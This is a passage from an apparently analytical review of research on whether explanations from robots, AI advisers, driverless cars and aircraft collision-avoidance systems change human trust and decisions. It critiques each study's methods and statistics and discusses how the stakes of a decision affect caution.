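Another advantage of these explanations is that the program derives them from the same tree it used to choose its action. Many explanations of AI lack this link. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that explanations of machine-learning models do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its decision.

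### Winikoff's experiment

Winikoff recruited participants through Prolific and randomly gave each of them full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read about a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue, in three situations each. In one situation, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I do not have a mixer." The full explanation added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes.

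After each situation, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether they believed it had done what it should. After the third situation with each system, they filled in a longer trust questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses.

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. Median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = .009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone (p = .04). Elsewhere the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, giving 3.17 for the robot and 3.0 for the drone, but the contrastive medians are higher either way. However, neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation, where the medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone.

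In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation (p = .010 and p = .012). In one of these situations, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula. In the other, a drone that had agreed to guide a rescuer flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. According to the paper's discussion, full explanations also reduced trust compared with no explanation, but that difference was not significant.

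Near the end of the survey, Winikoff showed everyone both explanations for every situation and asked which they preferred. They preferred the full explanation in the spatula and charging situations, the same two where it had lowered their confidence. He suggests that they preferred it in the spatula case because the contrastive explanation was meant for people wondering why the robot hadn't tossed the pancake, so it mentioned the spatula but not that the pancake was ready to turn. Preferences can mislead in other settings too. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) found that people rated written explanations of a simulated self-driving car as easier to use but predicted the car's behaviour better from a decision tree.

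### How much the experiment can show

With about 35 people in each group, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a modest benefit of contrastive explanations over none. For both systems, the medians differed by 0.17 points in favor of contrastive explanations.

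The groups also differed in what they did before rating their trust. People who received an explanation first answered nine questions about it, such as how detailed it was and whether it told them how the system worked. People without an explanation went straight to the trust question. Examining a text for faults may lower trust in a way that simply reading it would not, and commuters are unlikely to evaluate a taxi's explanations like this.

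Two of the full explanations for the drone mention a task of guiding a rescuer, which looks like a mistake because the drone's task was to deliver supplies to one. The contrastive versions leave this out. Some of the trust that full explanations lost may therefore have been due to this mistake rather than their length, but it can't explain the result with the pancake robot.

Most of the actions also needed no explanation. The robot took ingredients from the cupboard, and the drone handed over supplies when it reached the person who needed them. Only the drone's flight to recharge was nearly as puzzling as a taxi leaving the motorway two exits early. People who hear a machine explain the obvious may start to wonder what is wrong with it. Winikoff cites an earlier study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because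 the explanations contained nothing new.

Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice when a robot was about to burn the pancakes. The explanations might make people trust a faulty robot more, too.

Winikoff excluded 30 people who failed attention checks, which is routine. He then excluded another 27, a fifth of those left, because their answers to the single trust question and the longer questionnaire differed by at least 2 points out of 10. Careless people would fail this check, but so might attentive people whose trust changed from one situation to the next, and an experiment on trust should keep those people. Judging by the published averages, the groups ended up almost equal in size, so the exclusions probably didn't favour one kind of explanation by much.

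Participants had nothing at stake and did not have to decide whether to rely on either system, so the results concern attitudes rather than behavior. Their general trust in technology, which Winikoff measured at the start, correlated with their trust in the robot at 0.52 and the drone at 0.38. With systems this unfamiliar, people seem to have based their answers partly on attitudes they already had.

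### Why explanations and trust go together in surveys

Atf and Lewis (2025) seem at first to contradict Winikoff. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, they combined 90 studies and found that people tend to trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable. The correlation was statistically significant but moderate, and they conclude that explainability is neither the only nor the main influence on trust.

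A correlation between explanations and trust doesn't show that explanations cause trust, because systems that explain themselves may also be better in other ways. Silva and colleagues' experiment is another reason to doubt that explanations are the cause.

Silva and colleagues asked 286 people to answer multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual agent. One group received only the suggestions. Each of the other seven also received a different kind of explanation, such as a decision tree, the probability of each answer, similar past cases, or a description of what would have to change for another answer to be right. The agent gave wrong suggestions on five of the 14 main questions, and its explanations for those questions supported the wrong answer.

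No kind of explanation significantly changed trust, the number of questions people got right or how often they followed the agent, whether it was right or wrong. Average trust scores ranged from 60.5 to 66.2, with 63.1 for the group that got no explanations. The groups were about as small as Winikoff's, so modest effects could have gone unnoticed here too.

Silva and colleagues found that participants' ratings of how understandable and useful the agent's explanations were correlated with trust at 0.56. They interpret this as confirmation that an explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy. But they had also assigned the explanations at random, which is a better test of cause and effect, and they found no effect on trust. Participants who received no explanations still gave the agent an average explainability score of 158, higher than the 145 from those who saw probabilities. Their score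 must reflect something other than explanations, probably a general impression of the agent, and people with a good impression of the agent would also say that they trusted it.

Trust can also affect what people do with an explanation. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI helped people check facts. People who trusted the AI more made more use of its explanation (a correlation of 0.26) and less use of the underlying evidence (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If this is typical, the people most willing to use an AI's explanations are also the least likely to check them.

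### Supervisors who looked away

In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) asked 60 people to supervise a small robot while playing Snake, a video game in which a growing snake must not hit the walls or itself. Participants had to press a button if the robot entered certain squares on a map, such as the ones with comets. Half of them also heard that the robot's program was supposed to avoid those squares. A supervisor who trusts the robot can keep her eyes on the game, so Rosenthal and Carter took fast, successful play as a sign of trust.

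Each participant supervised the robot on three maps, for about a minute each. Overall, the extra sentence made no significant difference to how well people played, how quickly they reported the robot's errors or how much they said they trusted it. On the first two maps, people who had heard the sentence pressed more keys and lost the game less often, but the difference had gone by the third map. The change across maps was statistically significant for both measures (p = .045 and p = .014), but the comparisons within each map were not, so this is weak evidence of an early effect. If the effect is real, it disappeared after people had watched the robot for a couple of minutes.

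The sentence described how the robot was supposed to behave rather than why, which makes it closer to a guarantee without the proof than to an explanation. This may be why it affected how people judged mistakes. People who had heard the sentence and then saw the robot enter a forbidden square gave the highest ratings of whether it was malfunctioning. People who hadn't heard it had less reason to think anything had gone wrong. A passenger who doesn't know what her taxi is meant to do at a flashing amber light is in a similar position.

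### Explanations that helped people catch mistakes

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) gives the best evidence that explanations can help. In its experiment, people searched a simulated town with a robot scout that scanned each building and reported whether it was safe. The person then chose whether to take the time to put on protective gear or go in without it. Anyone who entered a dangerous building unprotected died in the simulation and had to start the town again.

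Wang and colleagues analysed data from 140 people who heard a robot's reports on whether buildings were safe. The robot was always right for some participants, but for others it had a faulty camera, so it sometimes missed gunmen and wrongly reported that a building was safe. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict, while others also heard how confident it was, for example "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or what each of its sensors had detected.

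| | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty robot: trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Faulty robot: correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Faulty robot: successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Perfect robot: trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Perfect robot: correct decisions | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
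| Perfect robot: successful missions | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved trust, decisions and mission outcomes when the robot was faulty, but made no significant difference when it was perfect. The explanations helped because they were different when the robot was wrong. For example, if the camera detected nothing but the microphone picked up hostile voices, the conflict lowered the robot's confidence, and a person who was told both readings could work out that the camera might be at fault.

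People followed the faulty robot more selectively when it stated its confidence. Wang and colleagues put its error rate at 16.7%, which can be combined with the published averages to estimate roughly how often people followed it when it was right and when it was wrong. Without explanations, they followed about 78% of its correct reports and 57% of its wrong ones. When it stated its confidence, they followed about 96% of the correct reports and 28% of the wrong ones. Few things that researchers have tried improve both figures.

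The trust ratings are more worrying. Without explanations, people trusted the perfect robot far more than the faulty one, as they should. When both robots stated their confidence, the ratings were almost identical (6.18 and 6.15). Wang and colleagues argue that people had reason to trust the faulty robot more in this case, because a robot that shows when to doubt it is more useful. That is fair as long as the person makes the final decision. But if two taxi firms explained every manoeuvre to passengers who could not intervene, the same pattern would leave those passengers unable to tell the safe firm from the dangerous one.

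People who heard only a percentage also felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage contains no information about that. They could tell when to put on the gear, but would not have known which part of the robot to repair.

Wang and colleagues had already measured trust while varying explanations and the robot's reliability, though they had not varied guarantees or how bad a mistake would be. Winikoff's 2017 claim that nobody had performed such experiments was therefore not quite right.

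### When an explanation is evidence

The reasoning behind Wang and colleagues' result applies to any explanation. Before a passenger hears an explanation, she has some view of the odds that the manoeuvre is right. The explanation should change those odds according to how much more often she would hear it when the taxi is right than when it is wrong:

new odds = old odds × P(explanation if right) / P(explanation if wrong).

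As an invented example, suppose that a taxi gets 90% of its manoeuvres right, so the odds that a given manoeuvre is right are 9 to 1. The taxi reports low confidence for 5% of its right manoeuvres and 60% of its wrong ones. When the passenger hears such a report, the odds fall to 9 × 0.05 / 0.60 = 0.75, or a 43% chance that the manoeuvre is right. When she doesn't hear one, the odds rise to 9 × 0.95 / 0.40, or about 21 to 1, which is a 96% chance.

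If the taxi gives an equally convincing explanation whether it is right or wrong, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. She has no more reason to trust this manoeuvre than she did before, even if the explanation reassures her.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which people who received long written explanations tended to believe whatever sounded plausible, without checking closely whether it was accurate or logical. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low, because wary readers may examine them more critically. This fits the fact-checking experiment, in which the people with less trust were the ones who looked at the evidence.

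### Explanations that made mistakes more convincing

Even an explanation that contains evidence of a mistake may not help. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

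Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five factors, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong as well. In one case it showed the applicant's final grade as a serious weakness, although the grade on the CV was above average, so anyone who compared the two could have seen the problem.

People noticed the bad scores to some extent. Their own ratings differed from the accurate scores by 15 points on average and from the inaccurate ones by 27. But the explanations made people rely more on the algorithm's inaccurate scores. People who saw the charts stayed closer to those scores than people who didn't (p = .003). The charts made no difference when the scores were accurate.

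A trust questionnaire would not have shown this, because the charts did not change how much people said they trusted the algorithm. The charts did make people feel they understood the algorithm better, raising their ratings from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. As with the proof in the robo-adviser experiment, people felt they understood more, but their judgments did not improve.

Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that the charts would expose the errors, but they noted when registering the study that explanations might persuade people instead. They found the harmful effect in an exploratory analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated. The errors were also unusual because they were large and always in the same direction.

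Several differences could explain why explanations helped in the simulated town and not in the hiring task. The robot's confidence was a single number that needed no checking, whereas the charts were useful only to someone who went back to the CV. People in the town also found out after each building whether the robot had been right, so they could learn which reports to doubt, while people in the hiring task got no such feedback. A wrong decision in the town also meant failing the mission, but a harsh rating of an imaginary applicant had no consequences for the person who gave it.

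### The average effect on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of experiments from 27 articles in which people classified things, such as deciding which of two answers was correct. It measured how many decisions people got right, not how much they trusted the AI.

| Comparison | Average improvement (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
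| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with explanations, compared with no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, compared with AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Nearly all of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 53% of the time.

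The true benefit may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which could come, for example, from not describing how people were assigned to groups. The average benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

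Explanations may lead to slightly more correct decisions only because they persuade people to follow an accurate AI more often, so a small gain doesn't show that people became better at spotting its mistakes.

Most of these experiments concern advice, which people can consider before acting, but an autonomous taxi usually explains a decision, such as leaving the motorway, after carrying it out. A passenger can still use the explanation to decide whether to end the ride or take another one tomorrow, but she needs some way to check it. If the taxi reports that it left the motorway to avoid a traffic jam, she can look at a map on her phone. If it reports that it braked late because it misjudged the distance to the car in front, she has nothing to compare that with and can't tell whether it is true.

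## Are people more cautious when a decision is critical, such as avoiding a collision?

A passenger worries more about late braking than a missed motorway exit because the next late stop could kill her. Winikoff wanted experiments to vary criticality, or how bad the consequences are if a system's decision is wrong. People often become more careful as the stakes rise, but they may not trust the system any less. In an emergency, the careful choice is sometimes to let the system act.

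### Two kinds of caution

The commuter who refuses a ride along the cliff road may trust the taxi less there, or she may only want more certainty. Suppose that she gains B if the ride succeeds, loses L if it fails, and neither gains nor loses if she stays at home. If she puts the chance of success at p, riding pays on average when

p × B − (1 − p) × L > 0, so p > L / (L + B).

Suppose B is 1. If a commuter would lose 1 from a failure, perhaps because she would miss a meeting, p has to exceed 0.5 for her to accept the ride. If she would lose 99, p has to exceed 0.99. If she thinks the taxi succeeds 95% of the time, she should accept the first ride and refuse the second, although her opinion of the taxi is the same in both cases.

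An experiment on criticality therefore has to measure people's beliefs about a system separately from their choices. Ordinary rating scales are too coarse to do this. If a crash is a million times as bad as the ride is good, p has to exceed 0.999999 for the ride to be worth taking. But a person who believes p is 0.99 and one who believes it is 0.9999999 might both circle 7 out of 7 for "dependable". Asking how many rides in a million they expect to end in a crash would distinguish them better, although many people find such numbers hard to judge.

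The alternative matters too. If the commuter would otherwise drive herself along the same cliff, a crash would be equally bad either way. Her average gain from riding instead of driving is

(the taxi's chance of success − her own) × (B + L).

A larger L can't turn this from positive to negative, so she should pick whichever driver is more likely to succeed. Higher stakes only make the choice matter more. If she thinks she drives slightly better than the taxi, she might let it drive on a quiet street to save effort but take over on the cliff.

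Higher stakes make it sensible to rely on an alarm *more*. Suppose a pilot gets a cockpit alert to climb, where following a false alert does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real one does 99. The pilot should follow the alert whenever the chance that it is real exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so a cautious pilot will follow many false alerts.

### Experiments that raise the stakes

Researchers can't ethically put people in danger of a crash, so most have used milder threats, such as a longer session or a smaller payment. A team at Humboldt University in Berlin used virtual reality instead. On a simulated planet, 65 participants repeatedly had to walk out of a capsule along a ramp, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. The atmosphere could damage the ramp, so they first had to work out which protective coating it needed. If they chose wrongly, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't turn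 back in time appeared to fall.

An automated assistant helped with the diagnosis. For 34 people it named the exact problem and the right coating, and for the other 31 it only narrowed down the possibilities. The assistant never made a mistake, but the researchers told participants only that it was very reliable and that they should always check it.

The ramp's height made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the assistant. But people who received the full answer checked it more when the ramp was high up than when it was near the ground. We would expect this from the threshold if belief stays the same while the stakes rise. The other group checked about equally at both heights, but they had to take some readings anyway to finish the task.

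People who received the full answer also checked less than the others at both heights, even though they reported less trust in their assistant at the start. Because the assistant was always right, the extra checking at 70 metres never caught an error, so the experiment can't show whether caution improved anyone's judgement. The researchers also excluded three people as outliers because they never checked anything, though these may have been the people who relied on the assistant most.

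Other experiments suggest that trust affects behaviour mainly when something is at stake. Chancey and colleagues (2017) told some participants that performing poorly would prolong the session without extra pay. Trust helped explain how often people complied with the automation in this group, but not in the group that faced no penalty. If this holds generally, vignette studies may underestimate how much trust matters, because their participants face no consequences.

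Risk can also affect attitudes more than behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice. In one of them, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, people's stated trust in an AI fell relative to their trust in a human adviser when the risk was high, but their reliance changed less. This is roughly the opposite of the Berlin result. Having a human adviser to compare with the AI may explain some of the difference, because it prompts people to ask who *should* advise them on a dangerous matter. In the largest experiment on certification labels, the stakes made no clear difference to how much a label raised trust.

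### Following a robot through smoke

People may follow a robot in an emergency even after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. The robot directed participants away from the way they had come in and against an emergency exit sign. All 26 followed it, although half had just seen it guide them badly.

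Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to mislead people. In further trials, some people followed the robot even after a member of staff apologised and told them it was broken. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers could stop people following it only by having it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

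These reasons suggest that the problem was what people believed about the robot rather than how much certainty they demanded. Staying in a burning building is dangerous too, so it makes sense to follow a robot that is even slightly better informed than you are. Participants who had seen the robot make mistakes had evidence that it wasn't better informed, but they seem to have given that evidence little weight. Some may have assumed that emergency guidance was a separate function that still worked.

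The experiment does not show that danger makes people less cautious, because nobody faced the same choice of exits in a calm building. Only 13 people had seen the robot guide them badly, and although all of them followed it, that result is compatible with up to about a fifth of the population refusing to. The researchers also suggested that their participants, mostly students, may have sensed that the fire wasn't real or followed the robot out of politeness.

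### Cars that give the wrong explanation

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) varied both the danger of the driving situation and the quality of the explanation. Its 232 participants, all in the United States, watched simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. The situations ranged from parallel parking to a pedestrian jumping into the road, and the car drove safely and lawfully in all 24 that were analysed.

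Participants saw each drive three times, with a different explanation each time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the wrong reason, citing a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The last version gave both the wrong reason and the wrong action: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

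| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant (p < .001). Wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving was identical. But a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may have faulty sensors, and one that announces a merge while braking may have a more serious fault. It is reasonable to trust such a car less, even after it has performed one manoeuvre well. The inference would be wrong if only the software that writes the explanations were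 faulty, but a passenger can't know that.

Seeing the same drive three times also drew attention to the errors. A commuter who looks at her phone during a single ride might not notice that the car said "cyclist".

Participants also rated each situation's risk of harm and driving difficulty from 0 to 10. For each extra point of harm, the share who would rely on the car fell by about 7 percentage points, comfort fell by 0.43 points and confidence in the driving fell by 0.22. For each extra point of difficulty, however, the share who would rely on the car rose by 6 percentage points.

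These participants were choosing between the car and their own driving, so they would have faced the same harm either way. Their answers would make sense if many of them thought they drove better than the car. They probably did, since most preferred to take control even when the explanations were accurate. Greater harm would then give them a stronger reason to take control, while greater difficulty would make them less confident in their own driving. Kaufman and colleagues didn't ask how well people thought they would have handled each situation, so the answers may have another explanation, such as a wish to feel in control when somebody might get hurt.

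The effects of harm and difficulty are also hard to separate because the two ratings correlated at 0.69. "Risk of harm" combines the likelihood of an accident with its severity, and criticality refers only to severity.

A wrong reason in the car's explanation lowered people's comfort and confidence less when the situation was more harmful, perhaps because comfort was already lower in those situations and had less room to fall. The content of the error had a clearer effect. Confidence in the car's driving was 0.45 points lower when it announced an action that would have caused an accident if carried out than when the announced action would have been harmless.

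### Emergency braking compared with ordinary driving

*The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Winikoff's design by testing three styles of explanation in each of three driving situations. Each of the 270 participants watched a car either follow another vehicle, change lanes or brake in an emergency. They saw it three times, once without an explanation, once with a neutral one and once with one that added soothing words.

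Trust did not differ significantly between the three situations (p = .700). It depended on the style of explanation (p < .001), and both kinds of explanation improved it. Explanations had about the same effect in all three situations (p = .757).

Criticality could still matter, because the experiment doesn't seem to have made one situation feel more critical than the other. People who watched the emergency stop felt at no greater risk than people who watched the car follow another vehicle (p = .907), perhaps because each person saw only one situation and the car coped well.

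Jin and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with the explanations in the emergency, by 0.31 points on a five-point scale, which they attribute to people wanting more transparency when the risk is high. But people were about as satisfied with no explanation as with either kind (p = .761), so their ratings probably reflected something other than the explanation. The analysis also treated the 810 sets of ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes differences between the situations look more certain than they are.

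The soothing words improved people's mood but did not lower perceived risk significantly more than a neutral explanation did. No style of explanation changed people's intention to use such a car.

### Fighter jets that pull up on their own

Some fighter pilots already fly with a system that acts in an emergency without their approval. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, levels its wings, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It acts on its own because the pilot may have fainted or be too disoriented to respond to a warning. But pilots can switch the system off beforehand, so it can only save those who trust it enough to leave it on.

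In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the real event is rare. Suppose that 1 flight in 10,000 would end in a crash, and that the system prevents 99% of these crashes but also pulls up needlessly on 1 in 1,000 other flights. In a million flights, it would save 99 aircraft and pull up needlessly about 1,000 times. The system would be well worth having, but more than nine in ten activations would be false alarms, and most pilots who experienced an activation would have seen only false ones.

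To keep automatic recoveries from annoying pilots, the Auto-GCAS engineers tested when pilots themselves would pull up. Pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and began to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers then worked out the earliest moment the system could act without pilots considering it a nuisance. That moment starts what they call the "nuisance budget", which ends at the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. An automatic recovery has to begin within this period, which is too short for a pilot to read an explanation and approve the recovery.

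The test pilots had other reasons for trusting the system. They had seen it work, and its manoeuvre was the one they had learned in training. They also liked a pair of arrowheads on the display that move together as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will take over. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use these arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the study's first year and likewise found that the cue could change how pilots fly. If an accurate warning leads pilots to fly lower, it can offset some of the safety that the system adds.

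Pilots may be more forgiving of a system's mistakes than they expect. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites a pilot who thought one mistake by such a system would probably make pilots turn it off. Yet the pilots Ho and colleagues interviewed said activations had not harmed the system's reputation, and they tended to blame its faults on hardware. On the whole, they seemed to trust it about as much as it deserved. Interviews can't show which of the system's features caused that trust, since every pilot flew with all of them.

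Few pilots can judge the system from their own experience. Only about 12% of 142 operational pilots in a later survey had experienced an activation. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, counted only four saves by mid-2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the software. It also reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the 3/n rule for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 pull-ups fail. This is much better evidence than any one pilot could collect, but pilots have to trust the people who ran the tests.

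### Collision alerts that pilots do not follow

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, issues a "resolution advisory" such as "climb" or "descend". It leaves the flying to the pilots, who are supposed to obey at once.

Pilots often don't follow instructions to avoid a collision. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar recordings from nine million flight hours over Europe to see how pilots responded to collision-avoidance alerts. Pilots followed 38% of them, and in 58% of cases they either did not follow the instruction or flew the opposite way. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the alert, but pilots were still not following almost a third of the instructions correctly. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, puts the share of opposite manoeuvres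 in the study at 34%.

These figures don't measure distrust. FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots told to climb or descend did not do so fast enough, but a pilot can fully believe an instruction and still react too weakly. The summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* states that the study did not examine why pilots failed to comply.

In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, described in *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots reported not following 15% of collision-avoidance alerts. The main reason (45%) was that they could see the other aircraft. Seeing it may convince a pilot that the alert is false. But if ignoring a real alert is 99 times as bad as obeying a false one, she would have to be more than 99% sure the alert is false to justify ignoring it, and she may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudging its path.

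The survey figure of 15% is also far below what the radar recorded. Pilots may count an alert as followed if they moved in the right direction, however slowly, and some may not remember or admit their mistakes. Surveys alone are therefore likely to overstate how well people respond to critical alerts.

In the experiments reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully with collision-avoidance instructions in 68% of runs. But on average they complied for 96.6% of the time that an alert lasted, so the same behaviour can look poor or excellent depending on the measure. When the aircraft carried out the instructions automatically, full compliance became more common, but the percentage of time in compliance fell sharply for one manoeuvre, a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have overridden this manoeuvre because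 climbing towards the height of an aircraft they are trying to avoid looks wrong, even when it is correct.

### Explanations before, during and after the event

An explanation that arrives before a manoeuvre can still affect how people respond. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that explanations raised trust more when they came before a car acted than after. But there is little time even then. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 people to cross a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car that took only a few seconds to stop. As it braked, the car either displayed its confidence, as 90% or 20%, or conveyed it indirectly by braking more or less smoothly.

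People understood the confidence percentage better than the braking and preferred it, and they viewed the car more favourably when it showed high confidence. But the car stopped every time, so a confidence of 20% did not indicate danger. A pedestrian who sees "20%" on a car that also projects a green crossing onto the road must decide which signal to believe, and the safe choice is probably to wait until the car stops.

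Explanations of emergencies may be most useful when people receive them weeks beforehand. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiments, training improved pilots' compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Pilots' reports also suggest that a warning of nearby traffic just before the instruction doesn't significantly affect whether they follow it. A taxi firm could similarly show new customers what an emergency stop feels like and what usually causes one. Passengers can't do much during the stop itself, but they would be less likely to mistake it for a fault.

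During the event, a person who has to act needs an instruction, and anything longer may distract her. Kaufman and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, yet drove more safely when they heard both what it was doing and why. As with Winikoff's pancake robot, people's preferences were a poor guide to which explanation served them best. These drivers could use the information to steer or brake, but a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi can't.

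Ships usually allow more time. Two freighters on a collision course may have many minutes before either has to turn, so a navigator supervising an autonomous ship could read the reason for a planned turn, check it against the radar and overrule the ship. Van de Merwe and colleagues have studied displays that show navigators this kind of reasoning. An explanation that would be useless in a diving fighter could be valuable here, even though a collision at sea can kill far more people. The usefulness of an explanation depends on how long a person has to act, which is separate from how critical the decision is. An experiment that compares a song recommendation with an emergency stop changes both at once.

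Explanations given after an emergency manoeuvre can correct what people learn from it, though they come too late to affect the manoeuvre itself. When a self-driving taxi brakes hard for a child the passenger didn't see, the stop feels like a false alarm. A recording from the taxi's camera could show the passenger that the system had worked. If the recording showed an empty road, the passenger would have good reason to trust the taxi less.

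## What do people do with real driverless cars and AI agents?

Passengers now take hundreds of thousands of driverless taxi rides a week, and many programmers let AI agents change files and run commands on their computers. Unlike most participants in experiments, they have something to lose if the machine makes a mistake. But they also choose whether to use it, which makes it hard to find out why they trust it.

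### A first ride with nobody at the wheel

In late 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 30 people in Guangzhou for their first ride in a driverless taxi (*An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, 2024). The taxi, run by the Chinese company Pony.ai, drove each of them about 15 kilometres through city traffic. Their average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13).

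A change in the questionnaire's wording may have added to the increase. Before the ride, people rated "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle", and afterwards they rated "I felt safe". Someone could agree more with the second statement because nothing went wrong on that one ride, yet feel no safer about taking another. Two experimenters also rode along, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without riding.

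Willingness to pay rose by 0.69 points among the 20 men but not significantly among the ten women. The measure was agreement with four statements, such as being willing to use a driverless taxi even at a higher price, so participants did not choose between actual fares.

A smooth ride is also very weak evidence of safety. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At those rates, an injury crash would occur about once in 160,000 Waymo rides of 15 kilometres, and once in 28,500 with a human driver. By the 3/n rule, a passenger would need about 85,000 rides without such a crash to be 95% confident that her taxi was safer than a human driver.

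A passenger does learn from one ride that the taxi can handle junctions and lane changes, which may correct an exaggerated fear. Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that companies offer free or discounted first rides, but a company with unsafe taxis could make the same offer.

### Riders and everyone else

Waymo's ridership has grown about tenfold since May 2024, when it gave 50,000 paid rides a week, Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Waymo itself announced a figure of more than 400,000 a week in February 2026, and FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, quotes it as saying "over half a million" in November. In California, passengers took a state record of 1,528,823 rides in September, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

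Americans in general have not become much more trusting of self-driving cars. Kelley Blue Book reports that in surveys by AAA, the American motoring organisation, the share of drivers who said they would trust one was 15% in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. The 2025 survey had 888 participants, so the rise from 2024 is barely larger than chance could produce. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers' comfort with robotaxis fell over that period.

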